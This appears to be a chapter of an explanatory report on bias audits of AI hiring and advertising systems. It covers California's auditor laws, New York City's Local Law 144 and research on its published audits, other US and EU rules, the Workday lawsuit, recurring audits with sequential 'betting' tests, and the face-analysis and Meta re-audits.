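Surprise checks can help too. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. They also cite an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits that missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

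A firm can still commission several audits and publish only the most favorable. Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to approved readers. If auditors also had to register each audit at the start, outsiders could see which ones the firm had abandoned.

### Firms' objections to giving access

Firms object that sharing records would violate people's privacy. Sharing only group totals with noise added largely avoids this problem for a first check, but a fuller audit needs real records. Zaccour and colleagues cite a UK regulators' proposal for a secure facility where approved outsiders could analyse companies' algorithms. They also note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, deals with privacy mainly when auditors publish their results and doesn't restrict what auditors can see.

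Firms also say that access would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system they reviewed gives auditors some confidential information. In NIST's face recognition tests, companies run their models through a custom interface that protects the models. A similar interface would be enough for a swap test, and a basic stratified test needs records of decisions but no code. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse either test, though a better one to limit who sees the code and training data. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors who sell such information to competitors should lose their credentials.

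Cost is a stronger objection. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron, and they acknowledge that broad AI audits could be expensive for start-ups. Costs can also make an auditor dependent on the firm. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a security incident at OpenAI, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

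Most bias audits would need far less computing. A swap test with 1,000 matched pairs takes 2,000 requests, plus reruns to measure how much the outputs vary by chance. A vendor could pay for one test of its model and share the results with all its customers, and each employer would then check its own cut-off and outcomes. Staff time and collecting group labels would probably cost more than the computing.

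### California's 2026 laws on AI auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups doubt that enough competent auditors exist. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to regulate AI auditors.

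The first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of an employer's safeguards against unlawful discrimination would seem to qualify. A researcher's uninvited swap test probably would not, because it examines a model's output rather than the company's controls.

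Registration is therefore compulsory for people who do this work, but the law does not require any company to have an audit. It sets these rules for registered auditors:

- They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- They may not audit a system or process that they materially helped to design, build or run.
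- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the firm's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the firm while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the firm for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

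The auditor must give the firm a report that states the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in access. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a vendor could keep a bad result private. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register.

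The second law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for recognition. Auditors can choose whether to apply, and no company has to hire a recognised one. When setting the criteria, the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the firms it assesses. Those firms may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

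If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early draft was much more generous to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its system, unless the person suing could prove otherwise.

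The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, opposed the second law shortly before it passed. It argued that the state should first decide which uses of AI need outside audits. It also objected that the law sets no minimum experience for auditors and doesn't explain how the state will identify the standards that matter in court. Companies might feel obliged to commission "voluntary" audits as a defence against lawsuits. These complaints about the drafting are reasonable, though the agency could address some of them in its criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) identifies benefits in outside assessment but warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

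Both laws have a more basic weakness by the standards that Raji and colleagues propose, because they let the firm choose and pay its auditor and do not create a central fund for audits. Banning fees that depend on the result still leaves an auditor with a reason to please the firm, which decides whether to hire it again the next year.

The Business Software Alliance would prefer to require companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which would leave them judging their own work.

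## Legal duties to audit and New York City's record

California's laws regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools but doesn't register or approve auditors.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued the detailed rule in 2023 and began enforcing the law that July.

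The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification, ranking or recommendation, but only if the output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the 2023 rule, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The invented screener qualifies because the employer rejects every application below 70 on the score alone. If a recruiter read every application and gave the score no more weight than work experience, the law would not cover the same model.

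The job must also have a link to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time. Searching a CV bank for people to invite doesn't count as screening, because they haven't applied yet.

An auditor is not independent if they have ever helped to build, distribute or use the tool, if they work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or if they have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The company can still choose and pay its auditor. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers, but the legal duty falls on the employer.

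For a tool that selects people, the auditor must report each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the sexes, the federal race and ethnicity categories, and every combination of the two, so the audit must cover Black women as well as women and Black applicants. For a tool that scores people, the auditor instead reports the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the overall median.

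The median is a poor stand-in for an employer's cut-off. Suppose 56 of the 100 men and 44 of the 100 women in the running example score above the median. The reported ratio is 0.79, even if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, where the ratio is 0.55.

The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The other employers may have been hiring for quite different jobs. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, meaning any data that doesn't come from real use. The city sets no threshold for significance and no standard for test data. It forbids auditors to infer race or sex, so they can't fill in missing labels using surnames and addresses.

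The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool and leave it there for six months after the last use. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of people, rates and impact ratios for each group. It also includes the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's other figures.

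An employer must tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

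Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. In one of the city's invented examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, compared with 75% of people in the top-scoring groups, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking laws against discrimination.

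New York City's law doesn't require a swap test, so an audit can miss a tool that scores applicants lower for having a woman's name. The required calculations also leave out age and disability. The city describes these calculations as a minimum, so auditors can add other tests and groups, but few do.

These rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the version that took effect in July 2023, and the department's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no newer rule in August 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city government's employees, including how it hires them, but does not amend the audit law.

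### What the published audits show

Nobody keeps a central collection of the audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits. Each audit covered a single tool and, where the report named it, a single position. Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights.

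At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone, and the groups in those comparisons are often tiny. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Some of the low ratios in the audits are therefore probably due to chance, and the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

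The high ratios are no more reliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. A few lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds to see how much this could matter. Suppose n people in a group are known to have applied, s of them were selected, and x applicants have no group recorded. If all the unlabelled applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

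s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if none of the unlabelled applicants were selected, and the upper limit is the rate if all of them were. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's example with the Native American applicants shows that a passing impact ratio might fail if the audit counted people with missing data. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The audit left out another 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If they were all Black, the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

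That assumption is extreme and can't be true of every group at once, but a milder one would also turn the pass into a fail. The ratio would drop below 0.8 if just 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected and the White rate stayed the same. Black applicants make up 15% of those with a known race, so one would expect about 38 of the 250 to be Black.

Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption about unlabelled applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%. Many of the published passes therefore depend on applicants whose group is unknown, though neither figure shows that the tools failed.

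Employers have to publish how many unlabelled applicants there were, but not how many of them the tool selected. Requiring both numbers would be a small change to the rule and would help. If the city's example had stated that 120 of the 250 unlabelled applicants were selected, the ratio for Black applicants could have fallen no lower than 0.63, again holding the White rate fixed.

Pooling data across employers and jobs caused a different problem. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. An applicant might therefore be reading about people who applied to other employers for other work, and the report wouldn't show position-level disparities like those Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

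Some employers' reports contained identical results. The reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably came from the same underlying analyses. The law allows employers to share an audit, but the reports didn't make the sharing clear, so someone counting them could mistake one result for several.

Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and some of it was worthless. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, which gives every group roughly equal scores regardless of how the tool treats real people. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

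In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was also above 1. This should be impossible under the city's definition, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law requires the date of first use, but 86% of the audits omitted it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result.

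### Null compliance

The 44 reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may be outside the law's scope, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it is.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. These low numbers don't prove that almost all the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that the tool's output doesn't "substantially" assist its recruiters. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private.

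Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they can't see which employers had to comply. Two employers could use the same model from the same vendor and have different legal duties because their recruiters give the score different weight, and only the employers know how much weight it gets.

Employers have an incentive not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily fines would total at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. This incentive may also explain why nearly all the impact ratios they found were above 0.8. Employers with worse results had more reason not to publish, so the published ratios can't be used to judge how hiring tools in the city perform in general. The students searched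 only about five months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024, while others gave up or avoided automated screening even though the city had brought no enforcement action. Whether applicants gained depends on how those employers chose people instead, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters who work without these tools.

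### The auditors' experience

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law wasn't very effective. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had commented on the draft rule, and several auditors with published reports declined to take part. The interviews therefore aren't a neutral sample, but they reveal problems that never appear in a published summary.

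Getting the data was one of the hardest parts of an audit. The employer has the duty to audit, but the vendor often holds the records and does not have to share them. Auditors said vendors were reluctant to release sensitive data, and one called the vendor the only adversary in the process. Auditors also described non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers that blocked access.

Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing records. One told Groves and colleagues that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results" if acting in bad faith. The city asks for an explanation if an audit covers only certain regions or periods, but it doesn't require the auditor to draw the sample from a complete list.

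Auditors said that people in the field were still inferring race and sex from names despite the ban. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. That assumption can't produce a selection rate for women, since nobody knows which applicants were women. Other clients collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

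The interviewees disagreed about what independence required. Some audited tools and also advised on fixing them. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and a few refused to call themselves auditors so that they could sell audit preparation, which paid better. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no equivalent ban. Some employers had a different department conduct early audits, on the theory that it was independent. This seems to conflict with the rule, which excludes anyone employed by the company.

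According to Groves and colleagues, vendors and large employers lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. Civil-society groups asked the city to drop the word "substantially", warning that it would let employers exempt themselves. Industry groups asked the city to keep the word, and the city did.

The auditors did see some benefits. A few said the law had persuaded clients to document their AI systems for the first time, or to let staff outside the technical team question how the company used them. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but a weaker one if later laws repeat the same design.

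### Enforcement since 2023

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the findings in more detail. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so gains if enforcement becomes stricter.

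The department depended on complaints, but complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it screened them, and they are least likely to suspect an employer that fails to give notice.

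The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found very little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

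Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask an employer how much weight its recruiters give to a score, so null compliance would be a problem for researchers but not necessarily for the regulator.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

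A new commissioner may change that. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes Sam Levine's first ten months in charge of the department as increasingly aggressive. The department has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The note is only a warning about what the department might do, and the commissioner's other early priorities, such as pricing and subscriptions, compete for the same staff.

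### Other laws on AI in hiring

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, the amendments don't require an audit, so an Illinois employer can break the law through the effects of a tool it never had to test. Employers in New York City can comply with Local Law 144 even if the audit shows a severe disparity.

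Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and required employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Testing for bias is optional, but a court can consider whether an employer did it, how well, and how the employer responded to the results. A careful audit might therefore help an employer's defence, an incentive that New York City's law does not provide.

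Separate California privacy regulations give larger businesses until 1 January 2027 to start notifying people before using automated technology for hiring and other significant decisions. People can opt out, with some exceptions. The regulations apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Having someone click "approve" isn't enough to exempt a business, because the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. New York City's test is based only on how much weight the score carries.

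Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, would have made employers assess their AI systems for the risk of discrimination every year and after any major change, though they could have done the assessments themselves. Rejected applicants could have appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while business groups pressed for a rewrite.

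The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes recruitment software as high-risk. The developer must check the data for bias, test the system and keep monitoring it once customers are using it, but can certify its own compliance without an outside assessor. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The Colorado and EU timetables have both been in dispute, so a company should check the current text and start date before relying on either entry below.

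| Law | Bias testing | Independent auditor | Repetition | Human use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Required | Every year | Not examined |
| Illinois, 2026 amendments | Not required | Not required | None | Not examined |
| California, civil rights regulations | Optional, but relevant in court | Not required | None | Not examined |
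| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Assessment of discrimination risk | Not required | Every year and after major changes | Appeal to a person where feasible |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Data checks and system tests | Not required for hiring systems | Continuing monitoring | Trained overseers required |

New York City is the only one of the five that requires an outside auditor, and it requires the narrowest set of calculations. None of these laws requires a swap test.

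### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio in New York City is now less likely to face a federal disparate-impact case. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs all federal agencies, including the EEOC, to give such cases low priority. The order's rationale, which also appears in the Justice Department's later opinion, is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race.

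Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that it doesn't demand equal results, since employers can raise the business-necessity defence. They also argue that a president can't repeal part of Title VII by executive order. The case for keeping disparate-impact law seems stronger for AI than for human recruiters. If a model has learned to penalise career breaks, there may be nobody whose intention a court could examine, and without that law the women it rejects might have no claim.

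Both sides have a point about incentives. An employer worried only about its impact ratio could adjust a model until the ratio reached 0.8 without checking whether the model selected good employees, but an employer with no liability for unequal results has little reason to look for them.

Local Law 144 would remain in effect if the EEOC withdrew its guidelines. The city modelled the law's impact ratio on them but wrote the formula into its own rule. The law's list of groups depends more on the EEOC, because the race and sex categories come from a form that large employers file with the agency. If the EEOC dropped or changed that form, the city might have to write its own list.

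State laws could face a more direct challenge, because the executive order also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. The Illinois ban looks more vulnerable than Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a disparity but doesn't hold them liable for it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits can continue without the EEOC, and the best-known one about AI hiring tools is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

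Workday argued that it only supplies software, and that its customers set the criteria and decide whom to hire. Mobley's lawyers replied that employers had handed part of the decision to Workday's tools, which made the company their agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found this claim plausible and let the disparate-impact case proceed. She reasoned that if software were exempt, employers could avoid discrimination law by delegating decisions to it. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

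In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday objected that these applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, which used its tools in different ways. Judge Lin held that they shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants, but neither this ruling nor the earlier one answered it.

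Workday's objection raises a serious measurement problem, because a ratio pooled across all its customers could overstate or understate the disparity. The plaintiffs would need results by employer and job, and evidence that the software caused the gaps.

The case also covers age, which audits under Local Law 144 don't have to measure, and vendors, which have no duty under that law. If courts hold vendors liable as agents, vendors will have their own reason to test their tools on real applicants and to give auditors the records that some vendors in New York City have been reluctant to release.

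## One-off tests and recurring audits

New York City requires a new audit every year, but between audits a vendor can update its model several times and an employer can quickly change its cut-off. An audit result that was correct for the system tested can therefore be out of date for the system in use.

Auditors can time their work in three ways. A one-off test measures one version of a system on one date. A recurring audit repeats the same protocol at intervals and checks whether the firm has fixed the problems that earlier audits found. Continuous monitoring tracks decisions as the system makes them and raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence of a gap between groups. An employer comparing two screeners before buying one may need only a one-off test, but it needs to keep checking once the screener is rejecting real applicants.

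### What can change between tests

| What changes | Example from the invented screener | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the model that produces the score | Both main tests, on the old and new versions |
| Prompt | The vendor adds the employer's job advertisement to the model's instructions | The swap test |
| Cut-off | The employer raises it from 70 to 80 | Selection and error rates, recalculated from the stored scores |
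| Applicants | The employer starts recruiting at different colleges | Selection rates and error rates |
| Staff use | Recruiters stop opening applications that score below 80 | Selection rates at each stage |

A swap test that reruns the same CVs would miss the last two changes. In the career-break example, 38 women passed and 22 more would have passed without a long break. If the employer ran a campaign to recruit parents returning to work, the number of women who failed because of a long break might rise from 22 to 35. Only 25 women would then pass, compared with 50 men, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.50 with the same model and cut-off.

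Gao and colleagues and Omar and colleagues compared older and newer models, and their results suggest that replacing a model can reverse a bias or make it worse. But both groups tested the models on invented cases, and neither followed one employer's or hospital's live system through an update. Their results therefore don't show how often updates change a bias in practice.

British police changed the cut-off on a face recognition system they were using, then reversed the change the next month. An audit done in between would soon have been out of date, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

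### The parts of a recurring audit

The auditor needs a fixed core of cases to compare results over time. Suppose the screener's auditor runs the same 500 matched pairs of CVs at every audit. If the gap grows from one point to four, a change in the CVs can't be the reason.

However, a vendor that hosts its own model can log every request, so it can learn the core cases the first time an auditor uses them. Each audit should therefore also include fresh, unpublished cases written to the same specification, say another 500 pairs. If the gap on the core falls to zero but the gap on the fresh cases is still four points, the vendor has probably tuned the model to the core. With 500 pairs in each set and a flip rate of 6%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points. The difference might also arise because the fresh CVs are closer to the cut-off, so it helps if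 the vendor keeps the old version running long enough for the auditor to test both versions on the fresh cases.

The auditor also needs a record of every version, with the dates when the firm changed the model, prompt, cut-off or recruiters' display. Without those dates, an auditor who finds a new gap in June can't tell which change to investigate.

Some changes should prompt new tests before the next scheduled audit. The lending platform Upstart runs its tests for disparate impact before every model update, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). An employer could add other triggers, such as a new prompt, a new cut-off, a new type of job, a marked change in who applies or a cluster of complaints. The contract should list the triggers, because a firm that can decide case by case whether a change is "major" has an incentive to decide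 that it isn't.

The firm also needs deadlines for repairs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, the owner of Facebook, sets unusually specific ones. Meta had to report every four months on whether it had met its targets for fair delivery of housing advertisements. If the outside reviewer couldn't confirm that it had, Meta had to explain the likely cause and the remedy. It could take at most 30 extra days if it could not yet fully explain the cause. After two missed targets in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure that could end in court.

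Someone should keep an archive of past audit reports and protocols, preferably a public one. Readers can then see whether a gap is shrinking and whether the firm has quietly dropped a metric on which it used to do badly.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Repeating a test raises the risk of false alarms, just as making many comparisons in one audit does. If an auditor tests each month's new applicants at the 5% level and there is no real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

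An auditor might instead add each month's applicants to the earlier ones and test everyone so far. These tests share data, so the risk of a false alarm is lower, roughly 20% after twelve tests, but it keeps rising with each one after that.

If the auditor knows in advance that there will be twelve tests, the simplest correction is to run each at a significance threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. Monitoring often has no planned end, and one correction for that case starts the threshold at 2.5% and halves it with each test. By the twelfth test the threshold is about 0.001%, so the test would detect a new bias only if the bias or the sample were very large.

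### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that lets the auditor check the results after every decision and stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system treats two groups equally. Each round, the auditor takes one man and one woman at random from the applicants and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The stake then changes as follows:

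new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result))

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must choose before seeing the two results. With a λ of 0.2, four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Man | Woman | Stake multiplied by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Fail | Pass | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | 1.2 | 1.15 |

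If men and women have the same chance of passing, gains and losses are equally likely and the stake does not grow on average, whatever λ is. If men pass more often, the stake tends to grow. The auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

To see why a $20 threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, imagine 100 auditors who each start with $1, test a fair system, and stop if they reach $20. Because the game is fair, their combined total stays at $100 on average. Nobody can fall below zero, so if more than five of them reached $20 on average, the total would average more than $100, which is impossible. The chance that a fair system ever triggers the alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor watches. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

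With pass rates of 50% for men and 38% for women, and a λ of 0.2, the alarm would take a little over 200 rounds on average to go off. A real auditor doesn't know the gap and has to learn how to bet. Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each round based on the results so far, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative λ is a bet that women do better, so the test can detect a gap in either direction. Learning takes extra rounds, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

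Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the repeated tests produced far too many false alarms. With the halving correction, they needed more data than the betting method to find a real gap.

The guarantee depends on how the auditor gets the applicants. They must be a random sample of the people the conclusion is about, or the auditor must know how likely each kind of applicant was to enter the sample and weight the results accordingly. An employer that sent the auditor its strongest male applicants first could trigger a false alarm. The method also doesn't solve the problem of pooling applicants for different jobs. If men and women apply for different jobs, the auditor should pair people who applied for the same one.

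Given enough data, the basic version will raise the alarm over even a trivial gap. To allow a tolerance of, say, two percentage points, the auditor bets half the stake on the men's pass rate being more than two points higher and the other half on the women's being more than two points higher. The alarm sounds if either half grows 40-fold, to 20 times the original total.

The method can handle a model that changes during the audit, but it is certain to detect a gap eventually only if the gap persists. A bias that the vendor fixes after three weeks might never trigger the alarm, even though it harmed the applicants rejected in those weeks. That is a good reason to combine monitoring with a new swap test at each update.

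An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a gap, so it should trigger a full audit. After the repair, the auditor starts again with a new stake. Each restart has its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so over ten restarts with a fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%.

### Face analysis, before and after

The best-known repeat of a bias audit followed up Gender Shades. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the same three companies' systems again and added two that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates in guessing the gender of darker-skinned women:

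| Company | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released updates within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini present the improvement as evidence that publicly naming companies works. It probably did work, because error rates fell sharply and quickly, and the two companies that hadn't been named, Amazon and Kairos, were doing about as badly as the others had before. But Amazon and Kairos have no earlier figures, so we can't tell how much they had improved on their own, and five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

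The re-audit used the same photographs as the first audit, which made the two results comparable but left unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other faces. Testing on a new set of photographs as well would have helped to answer that. The re-audit also showed that IBM's update, though an improvement, still left an error rate of about one in six, which a company's announcement of "improved accuracy" might not mention.

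### Meta's housing advertisements

ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could use Facebook to discriminate, and the company quickly promised a system to catch discriminatory ads. In a 2019 settlement with a fair-housing group, it agreed to restrict how housing advertisers chose their audiences. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers then tested the tools and found that demographic bias persisted.

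Meta's software decides who sees each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond to it, so an advertiser can choose a balanced audience and still reach mostly one group. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over this and over the targeting tools, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to correct the imbalance.

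The settlement measures "variance", which is roughly the share of an advertisement's views that would have to move between groups to match the audience the advertiser chose:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the views|

Each user's weight in the eligible audience depends on how many advertisements of any kind they have seen in the past 30 days. If men and women each make up half of that weighted audience but women get 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81% by race. Meta inferred race from surnames and postcodes.

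Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement ruled out any reviewer whom either side had already consulted on the case. For the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 views met the 10% limit for race, just above the 80.1% target. Guidehouse also confirmed that Meta met its targets for the first four months of 2024.

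These reviews were independent only in a weak sense. Guidehouse received totals that Meta had calculated, applied the agreed formula to them and compared the results with the targets. It ran no advertisements of its own, so it could do little to check the totals. The settlement let the reviewer ask for more information and set out a procedure for disputes, but that doesn't help much if the reviewer's only task is to confirm a formula.

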